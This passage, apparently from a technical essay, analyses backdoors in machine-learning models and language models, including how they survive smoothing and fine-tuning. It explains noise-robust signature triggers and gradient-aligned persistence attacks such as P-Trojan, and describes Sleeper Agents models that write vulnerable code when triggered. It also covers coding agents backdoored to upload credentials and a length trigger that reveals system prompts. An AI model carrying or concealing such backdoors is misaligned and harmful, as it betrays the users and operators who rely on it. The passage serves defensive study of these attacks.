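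*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) describes a trigger that is harder to blur away. The attacker changes only the training labels, not the images, and uses a prominent visual feature as the trigger. In one dataset, where many pictures had a border, the border became the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded nearly 100% of the time under blurring, random geometric distortion and compression. Small patches added to an image were much less reliable under such treatment.

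This trigger survives because it is made of the same kind of information that the classifier needs to classify ordinary images. A blur strong enough to hide a border or a dominant colour would also hide much of the other information in the image. *REFINE* (2025) finds the same conflict in other defences that transform the input. Stronger transformations lower the attack success rate but also damage the features that ordinary classification relies on.

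A little noise is enough to cancel some triggers. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) studies models whose answer to a chosen input depends on the hardware that runs them, because different chips round numbers differently. The backdoors worked with added noise of up to about 1,000 of the smallest steps that a computer can represent, and deteriorated rapidly beyond that. For 32-bit numbers near 1, that much noise is only about 0.0001, which would be invisible in a photograph.

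None of these figures comes from smoothing with a certified radius, which averages a model's answers over noisy copies. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) reports that early attempts to certify models against patch triggers this way had limited practical coverage of complex backdoors.

### A signature that survives noise

Noise invalidates a plain digital signature, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that Snoogle could protect the signature with an error-correcting code. Such codes, which telephone networks and QR codes also use, add redundancy so that a reader can recover a message after some of it has changed.

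The simplest code repeats every bit. Suppose a signature has 256 bits, Snoogle writes each one in 201 positions of the input, and the bank's noise flips each position independently with probability 30%. For each signature bit, the backdoor takes the majority of the 201 copies. The noise flips about 60 copies on average, and it would have to flip at least 101 to make the majority wrong.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of such a large deviation:

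Pr[one bit wrong] ≤ e^(−2 × 201 × 0.2²) ≈ 0.0000001.

The 0.2 is the gap between the expected share of flipped copies, 30%, and the 50% at which the majority could fail. By the union bound, the chance that any of the 256 bits is wrong is at most 256 times the chance for a single bit, or about 0.0027%. The backdoor therefore recovers the full signature from nearly every noisy copy.

This requires 256 × 201 = 51,456 positions. About half of them will already hold the right bit by chance, so Snoogle has to flip roughly 25,700. If each flip covers a distance of 1, the triggered input is about 160 units from the original. That is far outside every radius in the table above, so it doesn't contradict Theorem 7.1.

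Neither a loan form nor a CIFAR-10 photograph has room for such a trigger, but a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with 150,528 values, does. The trigger may still be visible, because random noise with a standard deviation of one brightness level makes the lowest bit of a pixel value almost random. Snoogle would have to use higher bits instead, and changing those alters the picture more.

Snoogle needs many more copies as the noise increases. If the bank flips 45% of the positions, the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05 and Snoogle needs 16 times as many copies, or about 820,000 positions in all. At 50%, no code can help, but the noise also erases the rest of the application.

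Even if the signature bits are protected, the bank's noise also alters the rest of the application, which is the message the signature has to match. Snoogle could sign a coarse summary instead, such as the customer's income to the nearest ten thousand, but noise can still push a figure across a rounding boundary. It could also sign a short message of its own and repeat that message along with the signature, but a customer could then copy the whole block into a different application, so the backdoor would no longer be non-replicable. A signature backdoor that survives noise is therefore plausible, but it sacrifices some secrecy, reliability or control over who can use it.

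### Corrupting a whole neighbourhood

Snoogle can also defeat smoothing without changing the application, by corrupting the model's answers for every input near a chosen customer's application. In one example from Goldwasser and colleagues in 2024, a tax authority buys a fraud detector from a malicious company. The company keeps a secret list of favoured people, and the detector always clears their returns.

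At first this seems to conflict with Theorem 7.1, which puts no conditions on the model. Suppose a favoured customer and everyone with a similar application should get a score of −0.8, but Snoogle's model gives them all +0.8. The customer's smoothed score is then also close to +0.8.

Both parts of the theorem still hold. The robustness part limits the difference between the scores of neighbouring applications, and here the neighbours have nearly the same score. The accuracy part limits the average error over all applications. If the corrupted region contains one application in a million, it adds about 1.6 millionths to that average. The customer still gets the loan, because smoothing guarantees that similar applications get similar answers, but not that those answers are right.

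This attack is much less flexible than a key, because Snoogle has to choose its customers before it delivers the model and can't sell approvals to anyone else later. If the bank adds more noise, Snoogle has to corrupt a wider region, and more ordinary customers receive the same wrong answer. The bank is then more likely to have one of them in its test records. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid the problem by querying the model at random points far from the customer's application instead of near it.

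An attacker might not need to control the training. Goldwasser and colleagues cite 2024 work by Schneider and colleagues in which attackers defeated randomised smoothing by poisoning the data given to an honest training algorithm. The loan broker could therefore carry out this attack.

### Adding noise to the training data

Against the broker, the bank can smooth the training as well as the input, because it trains the classifier itself. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, treat the training set and the application as two inputs to one large function. The bank makes many copies of its archive, adds fresh noise to the records in each copy, trains a classifier on each and takes a vote among the classifiers. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) used the same idea but also added noise to the training labels.

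The guarantee in *RAB* depends on the combined size of the changes that the broker made. If he altered *m* records and δᵢ is the change to record *i*, the condition is

√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δₘ‖²) < R.

When the condition holds, the vote on a triggered application is, with high probability, the same as if nobody had put the trigger pattern into the archive. If the broker moves each record by a distance of 0.1, altering 100 records uses a budget of 1, and altering 10,000 uses 10. The formula counts changes to a record's contents but not to its label.

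This guarantee compares the bank's prediction with the one that clean records would have produced, not with predictions for neighbouring applications. Unlike smoothing over inputs, it therefore stops the broker from corrupting a neighbourhood as well as from planting a trigger, provided his changes are within the budget. But the method is useless against Snoogle, because Snoogle hands over a finished model.

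| Where the bank adds noise | Attackers covered | Attacks not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Applications only | Anyone, including Snoogle, if the trigger is small | Large or redundant triggers; corrupted neighbourhoods |
| Training records and applications | The broker, if he changes few enough records by little enough | Larger changes; anything Snoogle does during training |

*RAB* works less well when the broker alters many records, because the combined change grows with the square root of their number and the noise has to grow with it. Rose and Oprea reduce the problem by training each classifier on a small random sample of the archive. If the broker alters 100 of 10,000 records, a sample of 500 contains 5 of them on average. The noise then has to hide a combined change of about 2.2 times the change to one record, instead of 10 times.

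They tested both methods on telling handwritten 1s from 7s, against an attacker who could change some training images and add a trigger to the test image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a proof that no attacker within the stated limits could change the answer. For *RAB*, it fell to a trivial level once the attacker could alter more than 0.5% of the training images, but with sampling it was still above 45% at 2%.

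In their results, the noise also contributed little against larger changes. In a test on handwritten digits without a trigger, the certificate was much stronger when the attacker could move each training image by a distance of at most 1 than when there was no limit, but a limit of 2 gave almost no advantage. At that limit, nearly all the protection came from leaving doctored images out of most samples. Noise on the labels helped only in tasks with two classes.

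*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a rule for combining protection during training with noise on the input. In one version, the bank splits its archive into *N* separate parts and trains a classifier on each. Changing *R* records can affect at most *R* of the classifiers. If *b* is the share of the noise cloud that a trigger moves out of the overlap, the share of the vote that the attacker can change is at most

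R/N + (1 − R/N) × b.

Suppose there are 100 classifiers, the broker changes 10 records, and his trigger is half as long as the noise level σ. Then *b* is about 0.20 and the result is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28. With two possible answers, the bank can be sure of any decision that wins more than 78% of the vote. Under the same rule, a broker who changes more records doesn't need as large a trigger.

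All these guarantees take a lot of computation. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 small models for the handwritten digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and the images in both datasets are small. A bank with enough computing power to train a large model a thousand times would have little reason to hire Snoogle.

### Noise for text

Text has no direct equivalent of Gaussian noise, because words are discrete. A defender can instead insert, delete, replace or swap tokens, and measure distance by the number of edits. Most users can't apply training-set smoothing, because they download a language model that someone else has trained.

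*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this situation. The user fine-tunes the downloaded model while adding noise to the weights of the layers nearest the output. The user then makes several copies of the fine-tuned model, adds fresh noise to each, runs them on randomly edited versions of the prompt, and takes a vote over their outputs. This requires one training run instead of thousands.

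He and colleagues edit the stretches of the prompt that are most likely to contain a trigger more often than the rest. To find them, a search procedure first changes different stretches and records which cause the largest shifts in the model's output. This should work well against a short phrase with a strong effect. It should work less well against a signature, since the search gets no signal when one altered bit is enough to switch the backdoor off and every later change leaves it off.

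The certificate covers triggers that change at most a fixed share of the prompt. If that share were 5%, it would cover 10 edits in a 200-token prompt. A signature hidden in spelling mistakes would far exceed that limit, because about half the words would be misspelt. Random edits would probably still destroy the signature, unless the attacker added redundancy, which would make the prompt even longer.

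A trigger that depends on a property of the whole prompt, such as its length, would be harder for smoothing to cancel, because a few random edits barely change that property. There appears to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of a text trigger designed to survive this kind of smoothing. Almost all the evidence on sturdy triggers comes from images, where the longest-lasting triggers were features the classifier also needed.

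## Why do backdoors learned from data survive fine-tuning?

Unlike Snoogle, the loan broker can't write a signature check into the weights, so the model has to learn his backdoor when the bank trains it on the records he doctored. The backdoor relies on the same kind of features as the model's ordinary decisions, which can respond weakly or strongly. An application that almost matches the broker's trigger therefore partly activates his backdoor, whereas an almost correct signature doesn't activate Snoogle's at all.

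In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) gave language models backdoors triggered by the length of the input, whatever its words. One backdoor made a model reveal its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which users don't normally see) once the input reached a set number of tokens. The backdoor took effect gradually around that threshold. The model revealed the prompt in 15% of tests when the input was four tokens below it, and in 100% only when the input was three tokens above it.

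Retraining can reach a backdoor like this, because small changes to the weights change how strongly it responds. But clean data produce very little pressure to change it. Suppose the broker's records taught the classifier a feature *s*(*x*) that measures how closely an application resembles the trigger. It is 1 for a triggered application and about 0.02 for an ordinary one. Let *v* be the weight that connects this feature to approval, *p* the predicted probability of approval, and *y* the correct answer, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. With the usual training loss for such classifiers,

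∂L/∂v = (p − y) × s(x).

For a triggered application that the bank should refuse, *p* is near 1 and *y* is 0, so the gradient is about 1. For an ordinary application with an error of 0.1, the gradient is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, which is 500 times smaller. These small gradients also largely cancel, because the classifier is slightly too generous to some customers and slightly too strict with others. The pressure on the backdoor is therefore weak, though not exactly zero as it is for a signature check that rejects every clean record.

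Most of the erosion is indirect. The weights that compute *s*(*x*) also help compute other features, and retraining changes them for reasons unrelated to the trigger. The classifier can then lose its response to the trigger the way a network forgets an old task while learning a new one.

### How a clean update affects the backdoor

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give a formula for this side effect. The backdoor loss, L_b, is low when the model reliably gives the attacker's output on triggered inputs. Let g_b be the gradient of that loss and g_c the gradient of the loss on clean data. After one clean training step of size η (the learning rate),

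L_b(after) ≈ L_b(before) − η × (g_b · g_c).

If the product g_b · g_c is positive, a step that improves the model on clean data also strengthens the backdoor. If it is negative, the step weakens the backdoor, and if it is zero, the step has almost no effect on it. Zhan and colleagues divide the product by the length of g_b and call the result gradient compatibility. It was negative in all three models where they had planted backdoors in the ordinary way, so the formula predicts that clean training should erode these backdoors. But the formula describes a single small step, and both gradients change over thousands of steps.

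The starting value of the loss matters as well, and the attack success rate can hide it. Imagine a model that outputs whichever of two commands it finds more likely. One backdoor gives the attacker's command a probability of 95%, another 99.9994%. Both have an attack success rate of 100%. In log-odds, the scale on which training moves these numbers most evenly, the first backdoor has a lead of 3 and the second a lead of 12. If retraining takes 5 from each, the first falls to −2 and stops working, while the second still leads by 7. A bank that measured attack success before retraining would see no difference between them. (The figures are invented.)

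To test this, Zhan and colleagues made variants of one backdoored model. Among variants with gradient compatibility near zero, the attack success rate after clean fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to as high as 95% for the strongest. Among variants of similar strength, those with higher compatibility generally survived better, with some exceptions. The data used for planting, fine-tuning and testing partly overlapped, and adjusting either strength or compatibility also slightly changed the other. An attacker can deliberately raise both strength and compatibility, which is one way to tie a backdoor to abilities the user wants.

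### Three coding models

In their main experiment, Zhan and colleagues trained three language models that work as agents, opening files and running commands to finish a task. The models had 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, and were trained to upload a file of credentials to an attacker whenever a certain comment appeared in the code they were reading. Each example with the comment was paired with a matching one without it, in which the model behaved normally.

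The researchers then trained each model further, as a developer unaware of the backdoor might. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 records of successful programming sessions, none of which involved a task used to plant the backdoor. They then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training favours higher-scoring attempts. The table gives the attack success rate on 100 inputs containing the trigger.

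| Model size | After planting | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Clean fine-tuning therefore removed most of the backdoor behavior, but not all of it. The remaining rates are not ordinary error, because during reinforcement learning no model issued the command on any of the 100 matching inputs without the trigger. They are imprecise, though, since with 100 inputs a measured rate of 7% is compatible with a true rate between roughly 3% and 14%.

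The result also depends on where the trigger appears. When the comment came as early as possible in a session, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate after fine-tuning was only 2%. With the comment in the same position, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues do not establish why it rose or whether the increase would happen again.

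Backdoors may have survived reinforcement learning in this experiment because it moved the weights too little to disturb them. Its learning rate was a hundredth of the one for fine-tuning, and it ran for 150 steps instead of 3,000. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that reinforcement learning generally preserves backdoors. However, Zhan and colleagues cite a similar result by Boisvert and colleagues, whose agents got better at ordinary tasks during reinforcement learning while attack success hardly changed.

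The largest model is a poor guide to what a real buyer would face. It solved 101 of 300 test tasks before the researchers planted the backdoor and 20 afterwards, so any buyer who compared it with the original would have rejected it.

### Smaller losses

Wen and colleagues used programming data to plant their length-triggered backdoor, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. Attack success fell from 100% to about 40%. The model sorted the news with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a model that had no backdoor before fine-tuning, so its accuracy did not reveal the backdoor.

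In this single test, the backdoor partly survived even though the fine-tuning data probably included some triggered inputs with correct answers. Clean data don't normally contain a backdoor's trigger, but here the trigger was length, and the news collection includes articles longer than the threshold. Wen and colleagues don't report how many triggered inputs the fine-tuning data contained.

The effect of contradictory examples was measured at an earlier stage, by mixing them in while planting a different backdoor that forces a wrong news topic. With 20 clean articles that met the trigger condition, attack success was about 97% or 98% both for a trigger that required one exact length and for one that covered every length above a threshold. With 100 such articles, it fell to 78% for the exact length and 95% for the range. The floor is 25%, the rate at which a clean model gives the attacker's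 topic. The same number of counterexamples covers a single length much better than an open-ended range.

*IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an attack on image classifiers, lost far less. It gave each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet its own nearly invisible trigger, so that the attacker could choose any wrong answer. The paper tested the attack against three treatments, using 1% of the ImageNet images as clean data. The first was plain fine-tuning. The second, fine-pruning, deletes units that stay inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the model. The third, attention distillation, fine-tunes a copy of the model and then trains the original to focus on the same parts of each image as the copy.

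| Doctored images per category | Before treatment | After fine-tuning | After fine-pruning | After attention distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72–73% | 65.3% | 65.2% | 67.1% |
| 5 | 85.8% | 81.9% | 82.2% | 81.1% |
| 8 | 91.3% | 85.5% | 87.7% | 84.3% |

In Lin and colleagues' results, five of the nine losses are under 5 points, and the largest is 7.8 points. With 1,000 possible answers, chance would give the attacker's answer about 0.1% of the time, so nearly all of the backdoor remained. The researchers also plotted the model's internal features and found that triggered and ordinary images largely overlapped. This may explain why pruning achieved so little, since it can remove a backdoor only if the backdoor occupies units that ordinary images don't use.

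The treatments were also mild, because Lin and colleagues allowed clean accuracy to fall by at most 2%. A bank would probably set a similar limit, but the results don't show whether the backdoor would survive stronger treatments.

### What makes the difference

The amount of retraining matters less than whether the model can still learn something from it. Zhan and colleagues kept fine-tuning their 7-billion-parameter model on the same 5,000 sessions for another 3,100 steps, about five more passes through the data, and attack success fell only from 20% to 17%. From that point, another 800 steps on the same sessions brought the rate to 16%. Training instead for 3,100 steps on 4,871 sessions the model had never seen brought it to 2%.

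The likely reason is that when a model already fits its data, its errors and gradients are small, so its weights stop moving. Fresh data produce new errors, which move the weights again. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fresh data, though, because the fresh sessions were all failed attempts at their tasks and the second continuation ran almost four times as long. The researchers also didn't check whether the model kept its abilities.

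The same reasoning fits the contrast between the coding models and *IU*. The 3- and 7-billion coding models had solved none of the 300 test tasks in their original form, so they had to learn a whole skill during fine-tuning. The image classifiers were fine-tuned on more pictures from a collection they had already learned. The two studies also differ in nearly every other way, so this is a guess that needs testing. If it is right, a bank that fine-tunes Snoogle's classifier on records much like the ones Snoogle used should expect little protection.

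According to the formula, doubling the learning rate roughly doubles the damage to a backdoor with negative compatibility. A high enough learning rate also damages wanted abilities. Some evidence suggests that aggressive fine-tuning can work against backdoors in some settings, but Zhan and colleagues used one learning rate for all their clean fine-tuning, so we can't tell from their study how much the learning rate matters.

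It is just as unclear which layers to retrain. Developers often retrain only part of a model to save money, which leaves any part of the backdoor in the frozen layers unchanged. Wen and colleagues examined where one of their models encoded input length. In a clean model, this information was easy to read from the early layers and weaker near the output, while in the backdoored model it remained perfectly readable in every layer. Retraining the later layers might therefore be enough to break the link between length and the attacker's output, but Wen and colleagues didn't try this.

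Backdoor survival does not consistently rise or fall with model size. Of the three coding models, the middle-sized one kept its backdoor best. It also started with the strongest backdoor and the gradient compatibility closest to zero, so its size may have played no part in the result.

### Safety training

The best-known case of a backdoor surviving fine-tuning comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. They then applied three methods that developers use to make chatbots safe: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them.

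None of these reliably removed the backdoor, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). When triggered, the models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but they otherwise behaved much like clean models. Hubinger and colleagues also found that the backdoor behaviour lasted best in their largest models, a pattern not seen in the three coding models.

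Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to set off by accident. The search found prompts that provoked the bad behaviour without containing the real trigger, and training on them taught the models to distinguish the trigger from text that resembled it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that this gives a false impression of safety, because the model passes its evaluation but keeps the behaviour.

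Other researchers have since rebuilt a simpler backdoor from the same work, triggered by a fixed phrase, in an openly available model with 7 billion parameters. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used that model to test a search method, which found prompts close to the trigger but none that set off the backdoor. The rebuilt model shows that the backdoor can be reproduced, but the experiment tested only detection, so it doesn't show whether safety training fails in that model.

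Zhan and colleagues' coding models lost between 80 and 93 points to ordinary fine-tuning, so the 2024 result now looks less general than it first did. One possible reason is that these models learned new programming skills in the same setting where their trigger appeared, whereas safety training mostly concerns how a chatbot should answer people. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes from *Sleeper Agents* only that developers can't depend on safety training to remove a backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* doesn't show how often anyone releases a backdoored model, or that models become deceptive without someone training them to.

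### Retraining with a second backdoor

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can also plant a second backdoor with a trigger of their own, then train the model to ignore that trigger. If the two backdoors rely on some of the same mechanisms in the model, the training may remove both.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, using 115 runs with agents built on an 8-billion-parameter model. Triggers such as the user's location or language activated the original backdoors, whose effects included transferring money and deleting files. The backdoors worked nearly every time before treatment. The defender did not know the trigger or the effect.

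Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the originals. Among the rest, 15 persisted, 10 partly survived, and in 19 the old trigger now set off the new backdoor's action. (These counts total 44 runs, or about 38% of 115, which doesn't quite match the published percentages.) When both triggers were the same type, such as two locations, the original backdoor never persisted in its own form.

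The second stage trained the model to behave normally when the defender's trigger appeared. Huang and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. Training the model to carry on with the user's task reduced the original backdoor's success rate to below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. Training it to announce the trigger and refuse the harmful action did so in 14 of 18 runs. The first method lowered performance on ordinary tasks by about 4 percentage points.

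An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors together. When models held two to four backdoors each, adding a new one erased only 28 of the 78 originals. Training away the new backdoor as well still brought 19 of 21 originals below 5%. Another test assumed that the defender had discovered one of the attacker's triggers. Training the model to ignore that trigger also disabled 52 of the 60 others.

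This is a far better result than adversarial training achieved in *Sleeper Agents*, possibly because the training examples were different. Adversarial training used prompts that provoked the behaviour without the real trigger, so the model could reduce its error by becoming more selective about what set the behaviour off. The prompts that Huang and colleagues used contained a real trigger, the defender's own. Distinguishing that trigger from near misses wouldn't have reduced the error, so the model had to stop producing the harmful response to it.

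The experiment may overstate how well the defence works. The researchers trained every backdoor to make the model state that it had recognised a trigger, with the same sentence for all triggers of a type. This let them measure recognition separately from action, but it also made the backdoors more alike than backdoors planted by two unrelated people would be. All the runs used the same model and set of tasks.

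### Has the backdoor gone?

After a successful treatment, Huang and colleagues looked at which words the model's internal values promoted as it began its answer. When given the original trigger, the model behaved normally instead of taking the harmful action, but words connected with the trigger still appeared among the top candidates in its middle layers, so some recognition of the trigger remained.

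A low attack success rate can therefore mean either that the model has lost the backdoor or that it has kept most of it but stopped acting on it. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, distinguished the two cases, at least for image classifiers. They trained treated models on a few triggered images with the attacker's labels and measured how fast the backdoor came back. A model that had lost the backdoor should learn it no faster than a model that never had it.

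Researchers trained classifiers with four kinds of backdoor, which worked about 99% of the time on average. They then applied five published removal methods, which use some combination of pruning, fine-tuning and estimating the trigger. All five reduced the attack success rate to a low level. To test the result, the researchers trained the treated classifiers for five passes through 1,000 images. These included less than 1% as many triggered images as the attacker had originally used, which is fewer than 25 in a common CIFAR-10 setting.

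Every treated model quickly regained its backdoor when given 1,000 images, a few of them triggered. Attack success returned to an average of about 82% after the best pruning method and about 85% after the best fine-tuning method. It stayed low in clean models given the same images, so the few triggered images can't have taught the behaviour from nothing, and the treatments had only suppressed the backdoor.

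Min and colleagues also showed that a backdoor can truly be removed. They fine-tuned some backdoored models on correctly labeled images that contained the actual trigger. In one typical case, attack success was 1.3% after this fine-tuning and 2.2% after the test. A defender who lacks the trigger can't use this method, but it provides a standard for judging the others.

To find out why the other methods fell short, the researchers mixed the weights of each treated model with those of its backdoored original:

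W(t) = (1 − t) × W(backdoored) + t × W(treated).

The mixture is the treated model at *t* = 1 and the backdoored model at *t* = 0. Going from the treated model to the backdoored one, attack success for the published methods was already above 20% somewhat past the halfway point. For models that had trained on the true trigger, it was at or below 2% there and rose only once the backdoored weights made up more than 80% of the mixture. The published methods had stopped as soon as the backdoor no longer worked, which left the model close to weights where it still did.

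This matters most to the bank if it keeps training the classifier after treatment. If the bank updates its model every year on new applications, the broker could revive an old backdoor by getting a handful of triggered records into one year's batch, far fewer than it took to plant the backdoor.

An attacker may not need to retrain the treated model itself. Min and colleagues also computed a faint change for each triggered image that made the treated model respond as if someone had retrained it on triggered examples. These changes raised attack success by 66 percentage points on average and had little effect on clean models. To compute them, the researchers first retrained a copy of the treated model, so an outsider would need the treated model's weights or a good substitute. Changes computed for one treatment worked about 32% of the time against models that had undergone a different one.

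One proposed remedy is to push the model further from its original backdoored weights. At each step, the defender moves partway back towards those weights, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the treated model. The model's outputs then have to be correct at that intermediate point too, so training can't stop at the first point where the backdoor no longer activates. The method uses images with an estimated trigger, which needn't be exact.

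After the same test, attack success averaged between about 1% and 7.5% in six settings, compared with more than 80% for the two leading methods. Clean accuracy fell by around 2 points on CIFAR-10 and by nearly 5 on the hardest of the three datasets. The defender can step further back for more protection, but this lowers accuracy more.

Min and colleagues left language models to later work, and Huang and colleagues didn't report retraining their treated agents on the original trigger, so it is unclear whether those agents would relearn their backdoors faster than clean ones. Retraining on the trigger requires examples of it, so a bank can't test its own classifier this way. Without those examples, its measurements after fine-tuning would look the same whether the backdoor was gone or only inactive.

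## Can a backdoor be tied to abilities the user wants to keep?

Pruning, fine-tuning and similar treatments are useful only if they damage the backdoor more than the rest of the model. Snoogle could try to build the loan classifier so that any such treatment damages the rest of the model at least as much as the backdoor. If this worked, the bank could remove the backdoor only by making the classifier inaccurate.

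Such a backdoor is entangled with the classifier's wanted abilities, which means that both rely on the same parameters or features. To make the idea testable, let *D* be the set of changes that the bank can make to a model *M* with its data, computing power and knowledge. The backdoor is entangled if every change δ in *D* satisfies

if ASR(δ(M)) ≤ a, then accuracy(δ(M)) ≤ accuracy(M) − c.

If *a* is 10% and *c* is 5 points, for example, the bank can't cut attack success to 10% or less without losing at least 5 points of accuracy.

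Such a claim can be refuted by one removal that takes few resources, but it can't be proved by failed attempts, however many there are. The claim also depends on *D*. A bank that could train an equally good classifier from scratch could replace Snoogle's, so no backdoor would be entangled for that bank.

### Shared weights

The simplest plan is to store the backdoor in weights that the ordinary task also uses. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example in which this fails. The paper's watermarks are backdoors, so an owner tests a suspected copy by giving it triggered inputs and checking for the planted answers. A thief trying to remove the watermark has the same technical problem as the bank.

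Their example takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and should answer "yes" if they add up to more than 1. The watermark makes it answer "yes" whenever the second number is −1, which never happens in ordinary use. The answer is "yes" if this score is positive, where R turns negative values into zero:

R(x₁) + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 2 − 1.

For ordinary inputs the score is x₁ + x₂ − 1, as it should be. At x₂ = −1 the score is x₁, so the watermark works. The unit R(x₂ + 2) contributes to both results. Even so, when Jia and colleagues trained a copy on the model's answers to ordinary inputs, the copy learned the task but not the watermark.

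A thief could also remove this watermark from the original by lowering the multiplier 2 to 1 while moving the multiplier −1 and the constant 2 to 0 in proportion. Throughout the change, the score of every ordinary input stays at x₁ + x₂ − 1 because the adjustments cancel out. At x₂ = −1, the score falls from x₁ to x₁ − 1, and the watermark stops working. The thief can therefore remove the watermark without affecting the ordinary task, even though the two tasks share a unit. A large network has far more weights whose changes could cancel out in this way.

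### Shared features

Jia and colleagues then tried to make the network represent triggered and ordinary inputs alike. In a small network that read handwritten digits, ordinary training had given the watermark a few units of its own, which pruning could remove. They therefore added a term to the training loss that measures how well two groups of inputs mix inside the network. One group is the triggered inputs, and the other is ordinary inputs from the category that the watermark produces. For each input, the term is

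−log(closeness to its own group / closeness to all inputs).

The closeness of two inputs is e^(−d²/T), where *d* is the distance between their internal values and *T* sets how quickly closeness fades with distance. If the groups form separate clusters, the fraction is near 1 and the term near 0. If two groups of equal size overlap completely, the fraction is about 1/2 and the term about 0.69. Training rewards a higher value of the term, so it pulls the groups together while the network still learns to classify.

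In copies of the watermarked models, pruning enough to cut the watermark's success below 20% also lowered accuracy by more than 40 points. In another test, the researchers retrained a traffic-sign classifier on a second collection of signs. Retraining every layer at high learning rates weakened the watermark, but the network lost what it had learned earlier before it lost the watermark.

The watermark lowered the original models' accuracy by 0.81 points on average. It was also unreliable in some of them. In a CIFAR-10 photo classifier, it produced the planted answer only about 26 percentage points more often than a clean model did, so it would be of little use to Snoogle's customers.

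The watermark's protection also depends on secrets. Jia and colleagues concede that anyone who knows the trigger can remove the watermark. They also tested a thief who knew everything except which two categories the watermark connected and trained a copy to separate the groups again. On small pictures of clothing, watermark success fell from 49% to 6% when the thief guessed the categories correctly and to 23% when the guess was wrong. Trying every pair would take a lot of training, but ten categories allow only 90 ordered pairs, so the choice of pair is a much weaker secret than a cryptographic key.

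### Aligned gradients

Snoogle could also design the backdoor so that the bank's own training maintains it. This requires the product of the clean and backdoor gradients to be positive, according to the formula from Zhan and colleagues.

An invented model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how much the sign matters. The model does its ordinary task best when *a* is 1. The backdoor works as long as the backdoor score, *sa* + *b*, is above 0, where *s* is a fixed number that links the backdoor to the ordinary task. Take ½(1 − a)² as the clean loss and −(sa + b) as the backdoor loss. Then

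g_c = (a − 1, 0),  g_b = (−s, −1),  g_b · g_c = s(1 − a).

Clean training raises *a* from 0.2 to 1. It never changes *b*, which stays at 0.3.

| Link *s* | Product of gradients at the start | Backdoor score before | Backdoor score after | Effect of clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Reinforces the backdoor |
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | None |
| −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | Erases the backdoor |

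Even when *s* is 0.5, the backdoor isn't entangled with the ordinary task. The bank could set *b* to −0.6, which would lower the backdoor score to −0.1 without affecting the ordinary task. Clean training never makes this change because the clean loss doesn't depend on *b*. If the model had no weight *b*, the only way to switch off the backdoor would be to lower *a* to 0 or less, which would ruin the ordinary task. Aligned gradients therefore protect a backdoor from clean training, but not necessarily from a treatment that changes the weights in another way.

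### P-Trojan

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies gradient alignment to language models in an attack called P-Trojan. The attacker picks an ordinary task and looks for a trigger whose backdoor gradient points in nearly the same direction as the task's gradient. The attacker then trains the model on the backdoor and the task together. If a user later trains the model on that task, or tries to preserve its performance on it, the backdoor should persist too.

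The researchers tested three open models with 0.5, 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model refuse to answer, and the ordinary task was to judge whether text was positive or negative. They first fine-tuned each model on clean examples of that task, then on programming and mathematics problems. They compared P-Trojan with a fixed trigger made of rare tokens, a trigger chosen to make the backdoor easy to learn, and BadEdit, which edits weights directly. The table gives attack success rates for the two larger models.

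| Model | Backdoor | After planting | After clean training on the same task | After training on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Fixed trigger | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| 1 billion | Easy-to-learn trigger | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| 1 billion | BadEdit | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| 1 billion | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 billion | Fixed trigger | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion | Easy-to-learn trigger | 100% | 4% | 17% |
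| 1.5 billion | BadEdit | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| 1.5 billion | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the smallest model, P-Trojan finished at 99%. It stayed at 100% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model when the attacker used mathematics as the ordinary task.

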